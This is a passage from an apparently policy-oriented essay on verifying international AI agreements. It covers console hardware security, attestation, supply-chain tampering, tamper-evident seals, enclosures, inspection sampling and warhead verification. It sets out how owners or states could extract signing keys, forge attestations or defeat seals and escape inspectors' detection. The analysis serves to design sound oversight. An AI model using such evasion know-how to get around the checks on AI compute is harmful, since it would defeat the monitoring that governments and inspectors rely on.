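Every location check assumes that the signing key is still inside the chip, and the chip's owner is in the best position to extract it. Makers of server processors mostly rely on data centre guards to prevent this. Makers of game consoles can't, because a console sits in the home of the person most likely to attack it. 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), a firmware company's notes on a talk by the Microsoft engineer Tony Chen, explains that companies sell consoles for less than they cost to make and earn the money back on games, so widespread piracy could ruin them.

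### A console built to withstand its buyer

The designers of Microsoft's Xbox One, released in November 2013, trusted only the main processor, because altering circuits that small would cost more than a pirate could gain. They assumed that the owner might have connected equipment to every processor pin. According to *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (Chen, 2019), they could not trust data from the hard drive, the flash storage or even the memory. Server makers protect memory less thoroughly, which made the TEE.fail attack possible.

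According to 3mdeb, Microsoft wanted an attack on its console to cost more than ten games, or about $600, but did not aim to make one impossible. At that price, an attacker has little financial reason to try.

A small security processor inside the main chip starts first. It checks each piece of software before it runs and releases each decryption key only at the stage that needs it. It also stops an owner from going back to an older, flawed version. RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the abstract of a conference talk, adds that each layer of software had its own protection and that the keys changed over time, so breaking one version did not let an attacker decrypt or run later ones.

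The Xbox One also had no equivalent of the ordinary mode that makes NVIDIA's accelerators so hard to account for. Outside a Developer Mode for people's own apps, it ran only software that Microsoft had signed. This came close to completeness for a single machine, since any console that was running was running approved software. Microsoft could do this because it approved every game anyway. An inspector using the same scheme for AI would have to approve each new version of a developer's training programs, which change often.

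Some technology from game consoles is already used in other computers. The Help Net Security interview *Inside console security* traces AMD's security processor partly to technology used in the Xbox One and the PlayStation 4. It also points out that a console maker can restrict access to memory more tightly than a PC maker can, because it doesn't have to support other companies' custom devices. An AI server with a fixed list of parts could have the same advantage.

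### Twelve years without a public breach

Chen said in 2019 that nobody had cracked the Xbox One or the PlayStation 4 for piracy or cheating in almost six years. Kotaku, however, says people considered the PlayStation 4 jailbroken by 2016. The Xbox One went uncracked for a little over twelve years, until March 2026, when the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented an attack on the original model at the RE//verse conference.

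TechSpot calls the Xbox One attack the first public, reproducible breach of the console's hardware defences. The attack gives full control of the console, from the first code that runs to the operating system. According to Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026), it also lets the attacker decrypt games and firmware. Microsoft cannot fix the consoles it has sold, because the attack works against code permanently built into the chip. Kotaku reports that the later One S and One X models have not been breached so far.

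Gaasedelen briefly disturbed the chip's power supply, a kind of attack that Microsoft had expected and tried to block. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* reports that a reliable attack required millions of tuning runs, and even then only about one attempt in 10,000 succeeded. It concludes that the console "was not poorly designed". Microsoft had limited the damage from a flaw in almost any layer, but all the layers depended on about 19 kilobytes of permanent code.

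The record looks encouraging because twelve years is probably longer than most AI chips stay in service, but it partly reflects a lack of interest in hacking the console. Windows Central's *The original Xbox One has reportedly been jailbroken* (2026) says that parts of the gaming community saw no need to, because Developer Mode already let them run emulators and other apps. The record also covers only public breaches. Researchers usually publish what they find, whereas a state that could forge attestations would keep quiet about it.

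A breach years later does limited harm to evidence already handed over. If a developer gives an inspector the hash of a dataset in 2027, extracting the chip's key in 2035 will not let the developer change that hash. But it might let the developer read anything still encrypted on the old machine, such as the inspector's test questions.

Microsoft's $600 target is hard to translate into a figure for AI chips. If it costs *F* to work out an attack and *m* to repeat it on each of *n* machines, the total is

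$$\text{Cost} = F + n \times m$$

Pirates can share *F*, the fixed cost of developing an attack, among thousands of households, so *m*, the added cost per machine, largely determines whether piracy spreads. A state pays the whole cost itself but also gets the whole benefit. Suppose that *F* is $50 million and *m* is $1,000 for each of the 1,250 servers in a data centre with 10,000 GPUs. The attack then costs about $51 million, roughly a sixth of the $300 million price of the GPUs at $30,000 each. A government willing to build such a data centre for a secret model would be unlikely to be deterred by that extra cost.

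### The case for letting owners override attestation

Some people thought that computers shouldn't be built to resist their owners at all. In 2003 the industry was preparing to add attestation to personal computers as part of a programme called trusted computing. In *Trusted Computing*, a paper for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, Schoen (2003) objected that the design treated a computer's owner as an adversary.

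Seth Schoen worried that companies would use attestation to dictate which software people used. Some online banks claimed to require Microsoft's browser, and customers who preferred another one set it to identify itself as Microsoft's. With attestation, the bank would know which browser they were really using and could turn them away. Microsoft could likewise shut out Samba, a free program that lets other computers share files with Windows machines. Supporters replied that attestation was voluntary, since an owner could decline. Schoen answered that people would face enormous pressure to accept if refusing meant losing access to services.

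Schoen proposed Owner Override, which would let an owner who was physically at the computer have it sign a report describing whatever software the owner chose. A virus could not do this, so a bank would still learn about changes the owner didn't know of. An employer would keep control of its office computers because it owns them. Princeton CITP's *Fixing Trusted Computing* welcomed the idea as a way to keep most of the security benefits.

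Schoen admitted that override would rule out some uses. Online games could not use attestation to stop cheating, and nobody could send data to an adversary's computer and control what the adversary did with it. Stefan Bechtold gave this drawback more weight in *Owner Override and Distributed Computing* (2003). He argued that override would defeat every service that has to authenticate software on the computers of possibly malicious users, such as projects that spread a calculation over many people's computers and need to exclude cheats.

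AI verification also needs chips that have no override. If AI chips had one, an inspector could still confirm that a report was new and signed by a genuine chip, but the developer could set the measurement to any value. This would be worse for the inspector than the theft of a key, because a thief needs tools and access to the hardware and may leave traces, whereas an override would be a normal function of an undamaged chip.

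Schoen's concern still matters, because a government could use the same technology to control what ordinary people run. One answer is to limit which machines the technology covers. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, so personal computers could have an override while chips in large data centres did not. Bechtold suggested letting companies receive accurate measurements but allowing them to use these only for security. A treaty could restrict inspectors in a similar way. But Bechtold saw that companies might disguise anti-competitive decisions as security, and a rival state might likewise use inspections to obstruct the other side's industry.

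### What a state can do that a console owner can't

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research institute RAND ranks attackers on a five-level scale. The scale concerns the theft of AI models, but it is useful here too. OC1, where OC stands for operational capacity, covers amateurs with a few days and up to $1,000. OC2 covers individual professionals, OC3 criminal syndicates and insiders, and OC4 the standard operations of leading state agencies. At OC5, those agencies treat the operation as a top priority and may spend years on it, with about 1,000 specialists and up to $1 billion. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assumes that treaty verification faces OC5 attackers.

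The equipment for TEE.fail was within an amateur's budget on this scale. Discovering the attack took much more skill than the budget suggests, but repeating a published attack doesn't require discovering it again. The scale is therefore a better guide to who could find a new flaw than to who could use a known one.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* divides attackers into commercial companies, well-resourced groups outside government, and states. According to the paper, companies are likely to exploit mainly software weaknesses, for instance by altering poorly protected firmware. The well-resourced groups might physically attack selected chips. States have laboratories that can edit a chip's circuits or read signals from inside it.

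The paper probably underestimates companies, since a developer that owns its servers could, for example, repeat TEE.fail. The paper also argues that physical attacks by states do not scale, because nobody could edit or probe thousands of chips one by one. That is reasonable for laboratory work on the silicon itself, but it does not apply to cheaper methods of taking keys. By the earlier estimate, one team could use these on 125 servers in about 31 hours.

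A state can also practise in its own laboratory, where outsiders would not see its failed attempts. Cankaya points out that attackers can build a copy of the monitored system, test their methods on it in secret, and use only those that work reliably. Spare machines would make this much faster. Suppose the Xbox attack took two million tuning runs of ten seconds each. One console would need about 231 days to complete them, while 100 consoles working in parallel would need a little over two days.

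Practice helps an attacker less against a system with several independent defences, because the attacker must defeat all of them at once in the real installation. Repeated failures there could also expose an attacker that wants to stay hidden, whereas a console owner could fail as often as necessary.

### Root keys in the makers' hands

A chip maker could help its government forge attestations without anyone opening a machine. Gloria Z considers this dependence on the makers' keys the hardest part of the technology to accept. Cankaya's worst case assumes that a government may be colluding with every company in its country.

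One side has more reason than the other to trust the same certificate. If China ran a data centre with Intel processors, an American inspector could be fairly confident that China did not control Intel's root key, though China might still have extracted keys from its own processors. If the United States ran the same equipment, a Chinese inspector would have to consider that Intel might be helping to forge the reports. China might also suspect that an American processor contained hidden functions, even when China was being inspected.

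If each report had to be signed with two keys, one certified by an American maker and one by a Chinese maker, neither government could forge a report with only its own maker's help. Gloria Z similarly suggests spreading trust over more keys. But if both keys were in the same chip, whoever designed or made that chip might be able to access both. If they were in separate chips, the owner might attach the second chip to the wrong machine.

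Gloria Z also mentions physically unclonable functions, which derive a chip's identity from tiny, accidental manufacturing differences. The maker would then not have to choose a secret and put it in the chip. Someone would still have to record which identity belonged to which genuine chip, and an inspector would have to trust that record. According to work cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the method's security and feasibility need more research.

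### Changes made during manufacture

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* ranks supply-chain tampering as a more serious threat from states than physical attacks on finished chips. A state that inserts a hidden weakness during design, manufacturing or packaging can put it in a whole production run, without having to open 10,000 chips.

Such changes can be extremely hard to find. Cankaya cites researchers who demonstrated a hidden change made by altering dopants, the traces of other elements that control how silicon conducts. They added no circuits and left the layout unchanged, and even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal the difference. Their demonstration shows that a capable manufacturer could hide a change this way, but it is not evidence that any state has done so to an AI chip.

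An inspector could take random chips to a laboratory and compare them with the published design. As with random questions to GPUs, a sample of 300 would probably include an altered chip if the prover had altered 1 per cent of them. Destroying 300 chips at $30,000 each would cost $9 million. If the change affected the whole production run, one chip would be enough. In both cases, the laboratory must be able to recognise the change, and the dopant research casts doubt on that. Baker and colleagues list a simpler task, checking whether a scanned chip matches its design files, as an open research problem.

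A state's ability to interfere with AI chips depends on where they come from. Production of the most advanced chips is concentrated in a few companies, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, so a government that wanted to alter them would usually need access to a foreign factory or a domestic designer. A state that makes its own AI chips doesn't have this obstacle, and foreign inspectors would have to trust hardware designed, built and owned by the state they were checking.

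### Open designs

Publishing the design would at least let both sides look for deliberate weaknesses and mistakes. OpenTitan and Caliptra are open designs for a root of trust, the small part of a chip on which its other security checks depend. According to Gloria Z, companies have put some open security designs into commercial products, including Chromebook laptops.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes one proposal to use such a design in a separate processor that monitors everything entering and leaving an AI chip. Both would sit inside a tamper-proof enclosure, and the monitoring processor would erase its secrets if somebody broke in. Engineers could concentrate their defences on that processor, but a flaw in it might undermine the rest of the system.

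A competing proposal spreads up to 10,000 tiny security blocks across the AI chip. Each would disable some of the chip's circuits unless it received a valid licence. At 40,000 transistors each, all 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5 per cent of an H100's 80 billion transistors. According to the paper, blocks this small are unlikely to have room for proper protection against power disturbances and leaks. That doubt is reasonable, because Microsoft protected the Xbox One's permanent code against power disturbances and Gaasedelen's attack still succeeded.

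Gloria Z expects the workings of chips to become public, as those of encryption methods and the Linux operating system are, because so many parties that distrust one another depend on them. The comparison is weaker for manufacturing. If open software has a reproducible build, anyone can compile it and check that the result matches the version in use, but people can't rebuild a chip at home to check whether the factory departed from a design that every expert approved. The hardware designer Bunnie Huang calls open hardware "necessary but not sufficient" for trust, because it does not address attacks on the supply chain.

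### Can two rivals trust the same chip?

Baker and colleagues doubt that current AI chips are secure enough, but they don't rule them out. They note that a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module in 2020 despite its high certification, and that low-budget researchers have defeated protections from several other leading companies. They also found signs that chip makers rarely invite outside experts to attack their products. One security specialist told them it is hard to persuade makers to give up performance for security.

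Some products have improved, however. People used to break the protections on iPhones regularly, but the publicly known methods now work only on phones that have gone several years without an update, according to an assessment that Baker and colleagues quote. Checks inside chips can examine code and data directly, while sensors outside have to infer what the chips are doing, and Baker and colleagues see this as a strong reason to keep working on chips. They conclude that without a major effort, these checks will probably have flaws nobody can repair. They allow that existing mechanisms might be good enough, and that states could start with other methods while better chips are developed.

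Gloria Z is more hopeful. She calls the security problems "numerous and fixable" and thinks years of deliberate attacks by friendly experts could build confidence. AI systems that are good at finding flaws will help attackers, but she expects them to speed up repairs too. She still counts the makers' control of root keys among the problems without a settled solution.

Hardware flaws can often be fixed only in the next model. Microsoft could update flawed software on an Xbox One, but it can't change the permanent code in consoles it has already sold. The parties to a treaty that depended on AI chips might therefore have to replace the chips whenever somebody found a flaw in their permanent code, or accept weaker evidence until the owner bought new ones.

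Cankaya recommends that researchers "strongly" lower the priority of building processors that two rival states could both trust. Cankaya writes that nuclear arms control specialists have tried for three decades to build such electronics and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. A review that Cankaya quotes found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system. Cankaya would instead let each side use devices it trusts and compare the results. Cankaya presents this as a working draft and asks experts to point out mistakes.

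The evidence supports all three on some points. Researchers with modest budgets have repeatedly beaten hardware from leading companies, and the Xbox One shows that careful design can delay a public defeat for years. The nuclear experience is the most direct evidence available on the narrower question of whether rivals can trust the same complex chip, and it favours Cankaya. Gloria Z's argument suggests the reply that researchers in the nuclear case did not have a large commercial market paying for auditable chips. Nobody has yet tested the prediction that this market will produce something a hostile government accepts.

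They also have different deadlines. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to develop monitoring features for AI chips and another four years to put them into wide use, or five and a half to eight years in total. Cankaya wants a system that states could install within weeks or months, which rules out new chips whether or not they would eventually be trustworthy. A treaty expected to last for decades could begin with Cankaya's approach and add better chips later, as Baker and colleagues suggest, in which case the dispute is mostly about what to fund first.

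### A regulated company and a rival state

Much of the case against shared chips depends on the prover being a state. A company under its own country's regulator has the machines but usually lacks the powers that make a state hard to check.

| | Company under a domestic regulator | Rival state under a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the machines | Full | Full |
| Machines to practise on | As many as it can buy | As many as it can buy or requisition |
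| Laboratory for altering chips | Might hire one | May have its own |
| Makers' root keys | Would have to steal them or corrupt the maker's staff | May compel a domestic maker to help |
| Influence over manufacture | Little, unless it designs its own chips | Considerable if the designer or factory is domestic |
| Power to enter sites and question staff | The regulator may have it by law | Inspectors have only what the treaty grants |

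Attestation could be useful for checking an ordinary company even if its engineers know how to defeat the hardware. To cheat, they would have to open servers, extract keys and keep false records, and several people would probably know about it. If a domestic regulator can seize a server without warning and question those people under oath, the company risks prosecution and the loss of its business. Google is a harder case because it designs the AI chips it owns and runs.

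A rival state can order its engineers to do the same work and protect them afterwards. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* therefore proposes that an attack should leave evidence for inspectors to find, as in nuclear inspections, instead of asking for chips that a state could never break. This standard is more realistic for machines that somebody has opened, but it doesn't help against reports forged with a maker's root key, because the forger never has to touch the servers.

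## Seals and inspectors: finding out whether a machine was opened

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, already looks for traces of tampering in buildings that belong to the states it is checking. It doesn't own the reactors or the uranium, and its inspectors cannot be everywhere at once, so they put seals on containers, hatches and equipment before they leave a site. A seal lets an inspector who returns months later find out whether somebody has opened the container, although it doesn't keep anybody out as a lock does.

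### Watching equipment that belongs to someone else

Since the 1960s the IAEA has used a seal made of a wire loop closed with a small copper and brass cap. According to the agency, the cap and its base have unique markings on their inside surfaces. An inspector examines the wire and the container, cuts the wire, and takes the seal back to headquarters in Vienna, where staff check that it is the original. An expert quoted in Nuclear Engineering International said the checking occupies about two people and is "relatively subjective", because they have to feel and study each seal for anything that worries them.

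Inspectors can check a newer seal on the spot with a handheld reader, so it doesn't need to go to Vienna. The reader also records who attached the seal, where and when. The seal is no larger than a coin and has patterns etched into its parts to make copying detectable. Inspectors also use fibre-optic seals. According to the IAEA's *Equipment Used in Safeguards*, they photograph each seal's unique signature after installing it and compare that photograph with a new one on every later visit.

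Cameras record operations that can take weeks, such as refuelling a reactor. Depending on the site, the IAEA receives the data securely in real time or its inspectors review them during a visit. The agency aims for what it calls continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record showing that nobody has diverted the material. In 2025 the agency verified more than 24,000 seals and maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

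The system needs the state's consent. Under the agreement discussed in *Containment and Surveillance* (2008), the IAEA may attach seals only where its detailed arrangements for the site provide for them. Inspectors must also be able to return and examine the seals, because an unexamined seal is no evidence of whether anything was opened. In June 2026 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said that inspectors returning to Iran would first check whether their seals were intact and whether any material was missing, according to Kelly's *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026). By mid-November, Iran had still not let them return to any of the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States had bombed the year before, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

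Seals would be less informative in an AI data centre than in a uranium store. If somebody takes uranium from a sealed container, an inspector can find that it is missing. A forbidden training run removes nothing, and the owner can start one without opening a server. An intact seal on a server is evidence of genuineness and isolation, because it suggests that nobody has reached inside to take the signing key or alter the memory, but it is not evidence of what the machine was computing.

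### Forty-three seconds

Even that limited evidence depends on the quality of the seal. A team led by Roger Johnston at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, studied 244 kinds of seal in detail, from cheap mechanical ones to electronic ones, and defeated all of them (Johnston 2006, *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals*). Defeating a seal means removing it and resealing the container without detection. The figures below are for the fastest attack on each seal by one well-practised person using low-tech methods.

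| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to defeat the seal | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Added cost of each further seal of the same kind | 62 cents | 9 cents |
| Time to devise the attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

Spending more on seals hardly helped. The most expensive seal cost 10,000 times as much as the cheapest, yet each extra dollar per seal added only 0.3 seconds to the average attack time. Johnston says that even seals used in nuclear applications could be defeated without a high-tech attack.

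The evidence that inspectors would have missed these attacks is weaker than the table suggests. The team developed 393 attacks but proved only 7 per cent of them in rigorous blind tests with the people who used or inspected the seals. Those people missed another 7 per cent in less formal tests. For about half, a demonstration or briefing persuaded the users that the attack would work. For the remaining third, the team had no user or application to test against, so it relied on its own judgement. The results also predate the IAEA's newer seal. They are strong evidence that a determined owner can get past an ordinary seal under an ordinary inspection, but weaker evidence that the owner could fool an inspector who knows what to look for.

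Johnston's main remedy is to train such inspectors. They should know the weaknesses of the seal they are using, handle attacked examples, and practise finding the signs. He estimates that 60 per cent of the attacks have simple, inexpensive countermeasures, more often in how people install and inspect the seal than in its design, and that another 27 per cent have feasible but harder ones. His earlier article, *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2005), describes defeating a seal as mostly a matter of fooling people, even when an automated reader does the checking. He later continued this work at Argonne, another American national laboratory, where his group's expertise included nuclear safeguards and tamper detection, according to Argonne (2012).

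He also proposed an "anti-evidence" seal, which holds a secret showing that nobody has opened it and erases that secret as soon as someone does. An ordinary seal has to preserve the evidence of an intrusion until an inspector arrives, which gives the intruder time to hide the evidence or fit a counterfeit seal. With an anti-evidence seal, the intruder would have to recreate information that no longer exists. The Los Alamos team built nearly two dozen prototypes. One displayed a code that changed over time in a way an intruder could not predict, and its parts cost less than $8. Johnston still expects that people will always find ways to defeat seals, including these.

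### An enclosure that forgets its key

A proposal for AI chips called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, uses the same idea. Like the open design described earlier, it puts a monitoring processor and an accelerator inside one enclosure. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) call the monitoring processor the guarantee processor and have it sign statements about whether the accelerator followed the agreed rules.

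In one version, a conductive mesh runs through the enclosure's walls. The device derives a secret key from tiny variations in the mesh's electrical properties, as in the physically unclonable functions described earlier, and the guarantee processor needs that key to sign. Breaking the wall changes the measurements, so the device can no longer derive the key. An inspector can treat a server that can't sign like one with a broken seal, and can check for this from another country.

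Deriving a key from the mesh may take seconds, which could be too slow to stop some attacks. Petrie and Aarne therefore consider adding sensors that react within milliseconds and erase the keys. The sensors need a battery so that the owner cannot disable them by cutting the power.

How strongly an enclosure should respond to tampering depends on what the treaty promises. For checking past work, Petrie and Aarne think it is enough that nobody could tamper with many devices unnoticed. For promises about future work, they want the enclosure to disable the accelerator permanently before an intruder can bypass the rules. Otherwise, a government could openly break the enclosures and keep using the chips.

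An enclosure could surround a chip, a server, a rack or a whole building. Manufacturers can add an enclosure around a single chip early in production, and an intruder would probably need advanced laboratory tools to alter the circuits. But the enclosure must also let out the chip's heat, which is up to 1,200 watts for an NVIDIA B200 accelerator. A rack-sized enclosure is quicker to design and needs less adaptation to each chip, but one successful break-in exposes many accelerators, and the larger surface has more room for flaws.

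Comparable enclosures have protected small cryptographic devices for decades. Petrie and Aarne found four products with the highest rating under FIPS 140, an American security standard, all from IBM or a company called Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken these four, although somebody did break an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne still think that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, and they cannot estimate what each further device would cost to open. That cost matters to an inspector because at $1 million per server, instead of the $1,000 assumed earlier, opening 1,250 servers would cost a state $1.25 billion.

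Tests on AI hardware have covered only parts of the problem. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), a talk at a security conference, reported eight trials of destroying a GPU with small explosives. Four destroyed or shattered the chip and one dislodged it. In the other three, the chip survived or the result was unclear. The arrangement changed between trials, so the results don't show how reliable any one design is. None of the trials tested whether a sensor would detect an intruder in time.

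Research on detection is at a similarly early stage. *Anti Tamper Radio* (2021) describes equipment that measures a computer's surroundings with radio waves and raises an alarm if the pattern changes too much. Petrie and Aarne point out that its detection tests had used only metal probes. TamperSec, which is developing enclosures for AI hardware, claims that its product prevents nanometre-scale changes to a chip, but jonathan h's job advertisement describing the product gives no test results.

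### Ten repairs a week

An enclosure that nobody may open is awkward around equipment that breaks. Suppose that one GPU in twenty fails each year. A site with 10,000 GPUs then has 500 failures a year, or nearly ten a week. If each failure means opening an enclosure, the chance that an enclosure with *m* GPUs stays closed all year is

$$P(\text{closed}) = 0.95^m$$

This is 95 per cent for a single GPU and about 66 per cent for an eight-GPU server. It is about 2.5 per cent for a rack of 72, so technicians would have to open almost every rack at least once.

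Petrie and Aarne suggest installing spare accelerators and leaving the enclosure shut when a few fail. In the same example, a 72-GPU rack that could tolerate eight failures would have about a 99 per cent chance of staying shut all year. Spares suit NVIDIA's NVL72 racks better than the grids in which Google connects its TPUs, where one failed chip complicates the routes between the others. At $30,000 per GPU, keeping eight of the 72 as spares costs $240,000 per rack.

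The IAEA faces a similar problem when work happens too often for its inspectors to attend. Sweden's planned store for spent nuclear fuel will need staff to seal, check and unseal transport casks roughly every day for decades. According to *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators*, current IAEA practice lets a site's operator either apply seals or remove them, but not both. An operator who could do both could open a cask and reseal it without an inspector present.

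Data centres could adopt the same rule. The owner's technicians would break the seal and replace the failed part, and an inspector would later examine the server and apply a new seal. Someone could copy the signing key during the repair, so the server would also need the key renewal described earlier before the inspector resealed it. Where the design doesn't allow new keys, the owner could replace the whole server and leave the old one sealed until an inspector collected it.

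### Cameras on the doors and racks

Cameras would help inspectors distinguish a repair from a theft. Data centres typically have them already, so the main change is to give the inspector access to the footage. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that both sides jointly monitor the entrances through which chips come and go, and estimates that this would be feasible in under two years. It cites the inspection rules of START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, as earlier work on such monitoring. It also suggests that inspectors count the chips inside by their unique identifiers, which could begin within a year.

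A camera on the door can show a server leaving the building but not what a technician does at a rack, and the TEE.fail researchers needed only minutes to take a key. Cankaya therefore wants continuous monitoring of who enters a data centre, which devices they touch, the outer perimeter, and the cables to the inspector's own sensors. Inspectors would check seals only occasionally, by random sample. Cankaya uses seals as one layer of defence because full protection against a highly capable tamperer is unlikely soon, if ever. If necessary, Cankaya would add guards of diverse backgrounds.

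The owner also controls the building's power, lighting and network, so the cameras need protection too. The IAEA puts seals on its own equipment for this reason. Baker and colleagues suggest putting an inspector's monitoring devices in tamper-evident enclosures and routinely inspecting a random sample of them. Each side would examine the devices beforehand, since the developer may fear that a camera or sensor is there to steal its secrets.

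### How many machines to check

An inspector who can't examine every machine has to decide how many are enough. Suppose a site has *N* machines, the owner has altered *k* of them, and the inspector examines *n* at random. The chance that the sample includes at least one altered machine is

$$P = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-k}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}} \approx 1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)^k$$

The fraction counts the samples that avoid every altered machine and divides them by all possible samples. The approximation treats each altered machine as having a separate chance *n*/*N* of ending up in the sample. For 300 checks among 10,000 machines, the results are:

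| Altered machines | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 78% |
| 100 | 95% |

Sampling is therefore good at exposing widespread tampering but poor at finding a single altered machine. The inspector would need to examine 9,500 machines to have a 95 per cent chance of including the altered one.

The figures in the table also hold only if the inspector always notices tampering. If the inspector notices it with probability *q*, then *n*/*N* in the approximation becomes *qn*/*N*. With 100 altered machines and a *q* of one half, the chance of finding at least one falls from 95 to 78 per cent. If *q* is one in ten, it falls to 26 per cent. Training that doubles *q* improves the chance of detection as much as doubling the sample does, and Johnston's results suggest that it may be far cheaper.

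One stolen key can sign reports for any number of invented machines, so a 3 per cent chance of finding the server it came from is not enough. Sampling therefore has to be combined with the list of processors described earlier, which limits each key to one server. To hide what 100 GPUs are doing, the owner would then have to take keys from at least 13 eight-GPU servers. An inspector who examined about 256 of the site's 1,250 servers would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of the 13. That is about a fifth of the servers, a much larger share than 300 of 10,000, because the tampering is concentrated in fewer machines.

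Camera footage can further improve the odds of detection. If it shows that technicians opened 20 racks in a month, the inspector can examine all 20 and use the random sample to look for intrusions that the cameras missed. Inspectors should also examine retired servers, because an owner could otherwise keep an altered server out of the sample by scrapping it before the visit.

Some machines are too important to check only by random sampling. If 50 servers hold the inspector's confidential test questions, a thief needs only one of them to read the questions, so the inspector should check all 50 before loading the questions and watch them until the test is over. Even a thorough check can miss a well-hidden intrusion, so records of what the site computed still need support from evidence that doesn't depend on the keys, such as power readings and recomputation.

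### A cheat who must stay hidden

The case for accepting imperfect checks assumes that the cheater wants to avoid being caught. Cankaya takes this assumption from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, who use the term "covert adversaries" for parties that will cheat if they can do so without being caught. An attacker who doesn't mind discovery can keep trying until it succeeds, but a state that wants its rivals to keep obeying a treaty while it breaks the rules has to avoid discovery every time. Inspectors can then concentrate on catching one mistake instead of making every machine impossible to break into.

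This is the condition *pL* > *G* from the private AI services, except that *p* now depends partly on the inspector's sampling. The loss from being caught must be more than 33 times the gain from cheating if the chance of discovery is 3 per cent, but only slightly larger than the gain if the chance is 95 per cent.

Repeated visits help if the evidence lasts. An inspector who draws a new sample of 300 each month has about a 31 per cent chance over a year of examining the one altered machine among 10,000. Combining different kinds of check also helps. If cameras have a 50 per cent chance of catching the intruder and one sample has a 3 per cent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 52 per cent, provided they fail independently. They may not fail independently, since the owner might bribe an inspector who both reviews the footage and checks the seals.

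Cankaya adds that a cheat would have to keep the inspector's equipment producing plausible results, because the inspector would notice if they stopped. This makes an attack harder, but it still isn't safe to assume that a cheat will be patient. Random inspection deters a state only while it wants the treaty to survive. The site in the example can perform 10²⁴ operations in 28 hours, and a state may decide that the finished model is worth more than the treaty. It would then have less reason to hide and could refuse inspectors entry, as Iran has done.

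### Alarms with innocent causes

An owner who cheats may also hope that the inspector will mistake tampering for a fault. Seals wear, sensors drift and technicians knock things loose. Suppose one intact seal in 100 looks damaged. An inspector who samples 300 machines will then get about three false alarms per visit. If the owner has altered 100 of the site's 10,000 machines, the sample will also include about three of those, so about half the alarms will be real. If the owner has altered only one machine, there will be, on average, about a hundred false alarms for every real one.

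Electronic enclosures could have the same problem. If each of 10,000 enclosures gave one false alarm in a century, the site would have 100 a year, or about two a week. If each alarm destroyed a $30,000 accelerator, the owner would lose $3 million a year, and the damage might make it harder for investigators to tell what had gone wrong. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator regularly send a signal that all is well, and that staff investigate any accelerator that misses one. A cut cable would also stop the signal.

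Cankaya sees danger in both ways of handling doubtful alarms. If the inspector accepts every innocent explanation, deterrence fails. For example, if the inspector finds altered machines 95 per cent of the time but can prove deliberate tampering in only one in ten of those cases, the effective chance of being caught is 9.5 per cent. To deter the owner, the loss from being caught must then be more than ten times the gain from cheating. If the inspector treats every fault as a violation, the treaty will soon collapse. Cankaya cites the mistaken assessment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous evidence.

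Testing the equipment before the treaty takes effect would give both sides a record of how often it fails and why. An inspector could then recognise an unusual number of alarms, or alarms concentrated in the servers that had done the most sensitive work. The parties could also agree that a server with a broken seal stays switched off until an inspector has examined it, so an owner who claimed frequent accidents would lose computing time.

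Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on a series of steps for investigating an alarm. Each step would require more disclosure than the last, and the process must end by attributing the alarm to either a technical fault or malice. The last steps will be the hardest to negotiate. To find out why an alarm went off, an inspector may need to open a server that holds the developer's most valuable model, and even an honest developer would have good reason to refuse.

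## Nuclear warhead inspection: proving a fact without showing the object

The owner of a nuclear warhead has an even stronger reason to keep inspectors from looking inside. An inspector who examined one closely could confirm it was real, but would also learn how to build one. According to Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues in *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads*, this paradox has been a problem for arms control for more than five decades.

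American and Russian negotiators mostly avoided the problem of inspecting warheads. Their agreements limited deployed strategic weapons, which inspectors could check by counting missile silos, submarines and bombers. As Glaser, Barak and Goldston explain in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, an agreement that also covered warheads in storage or awaiting dismantlement would need a way to check the warheads themselves, because a state could otherwise dismantle dummies and keep the real ones.

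Plutonium and uranium emit gamma rays and neutrons, so a detector can examine a warhead through a closed container. But a detailed measurement would reveal the design. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-armed states from helping others acquire nuclear weapons, and according to Shea's *The Trilateral Initiative*, the IAEA accepted that this limited what its own inspectors could learn.

### Who brings the instrument, and who keeps it

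The usual proposal is an information barrier, in which an instrument takes the full measurement, analyses it internally, and shows the inspector only a green or red light. A trusted execution environment would do much the same job in a confidential AI test, handling secret data and releasing only an agreed answer.

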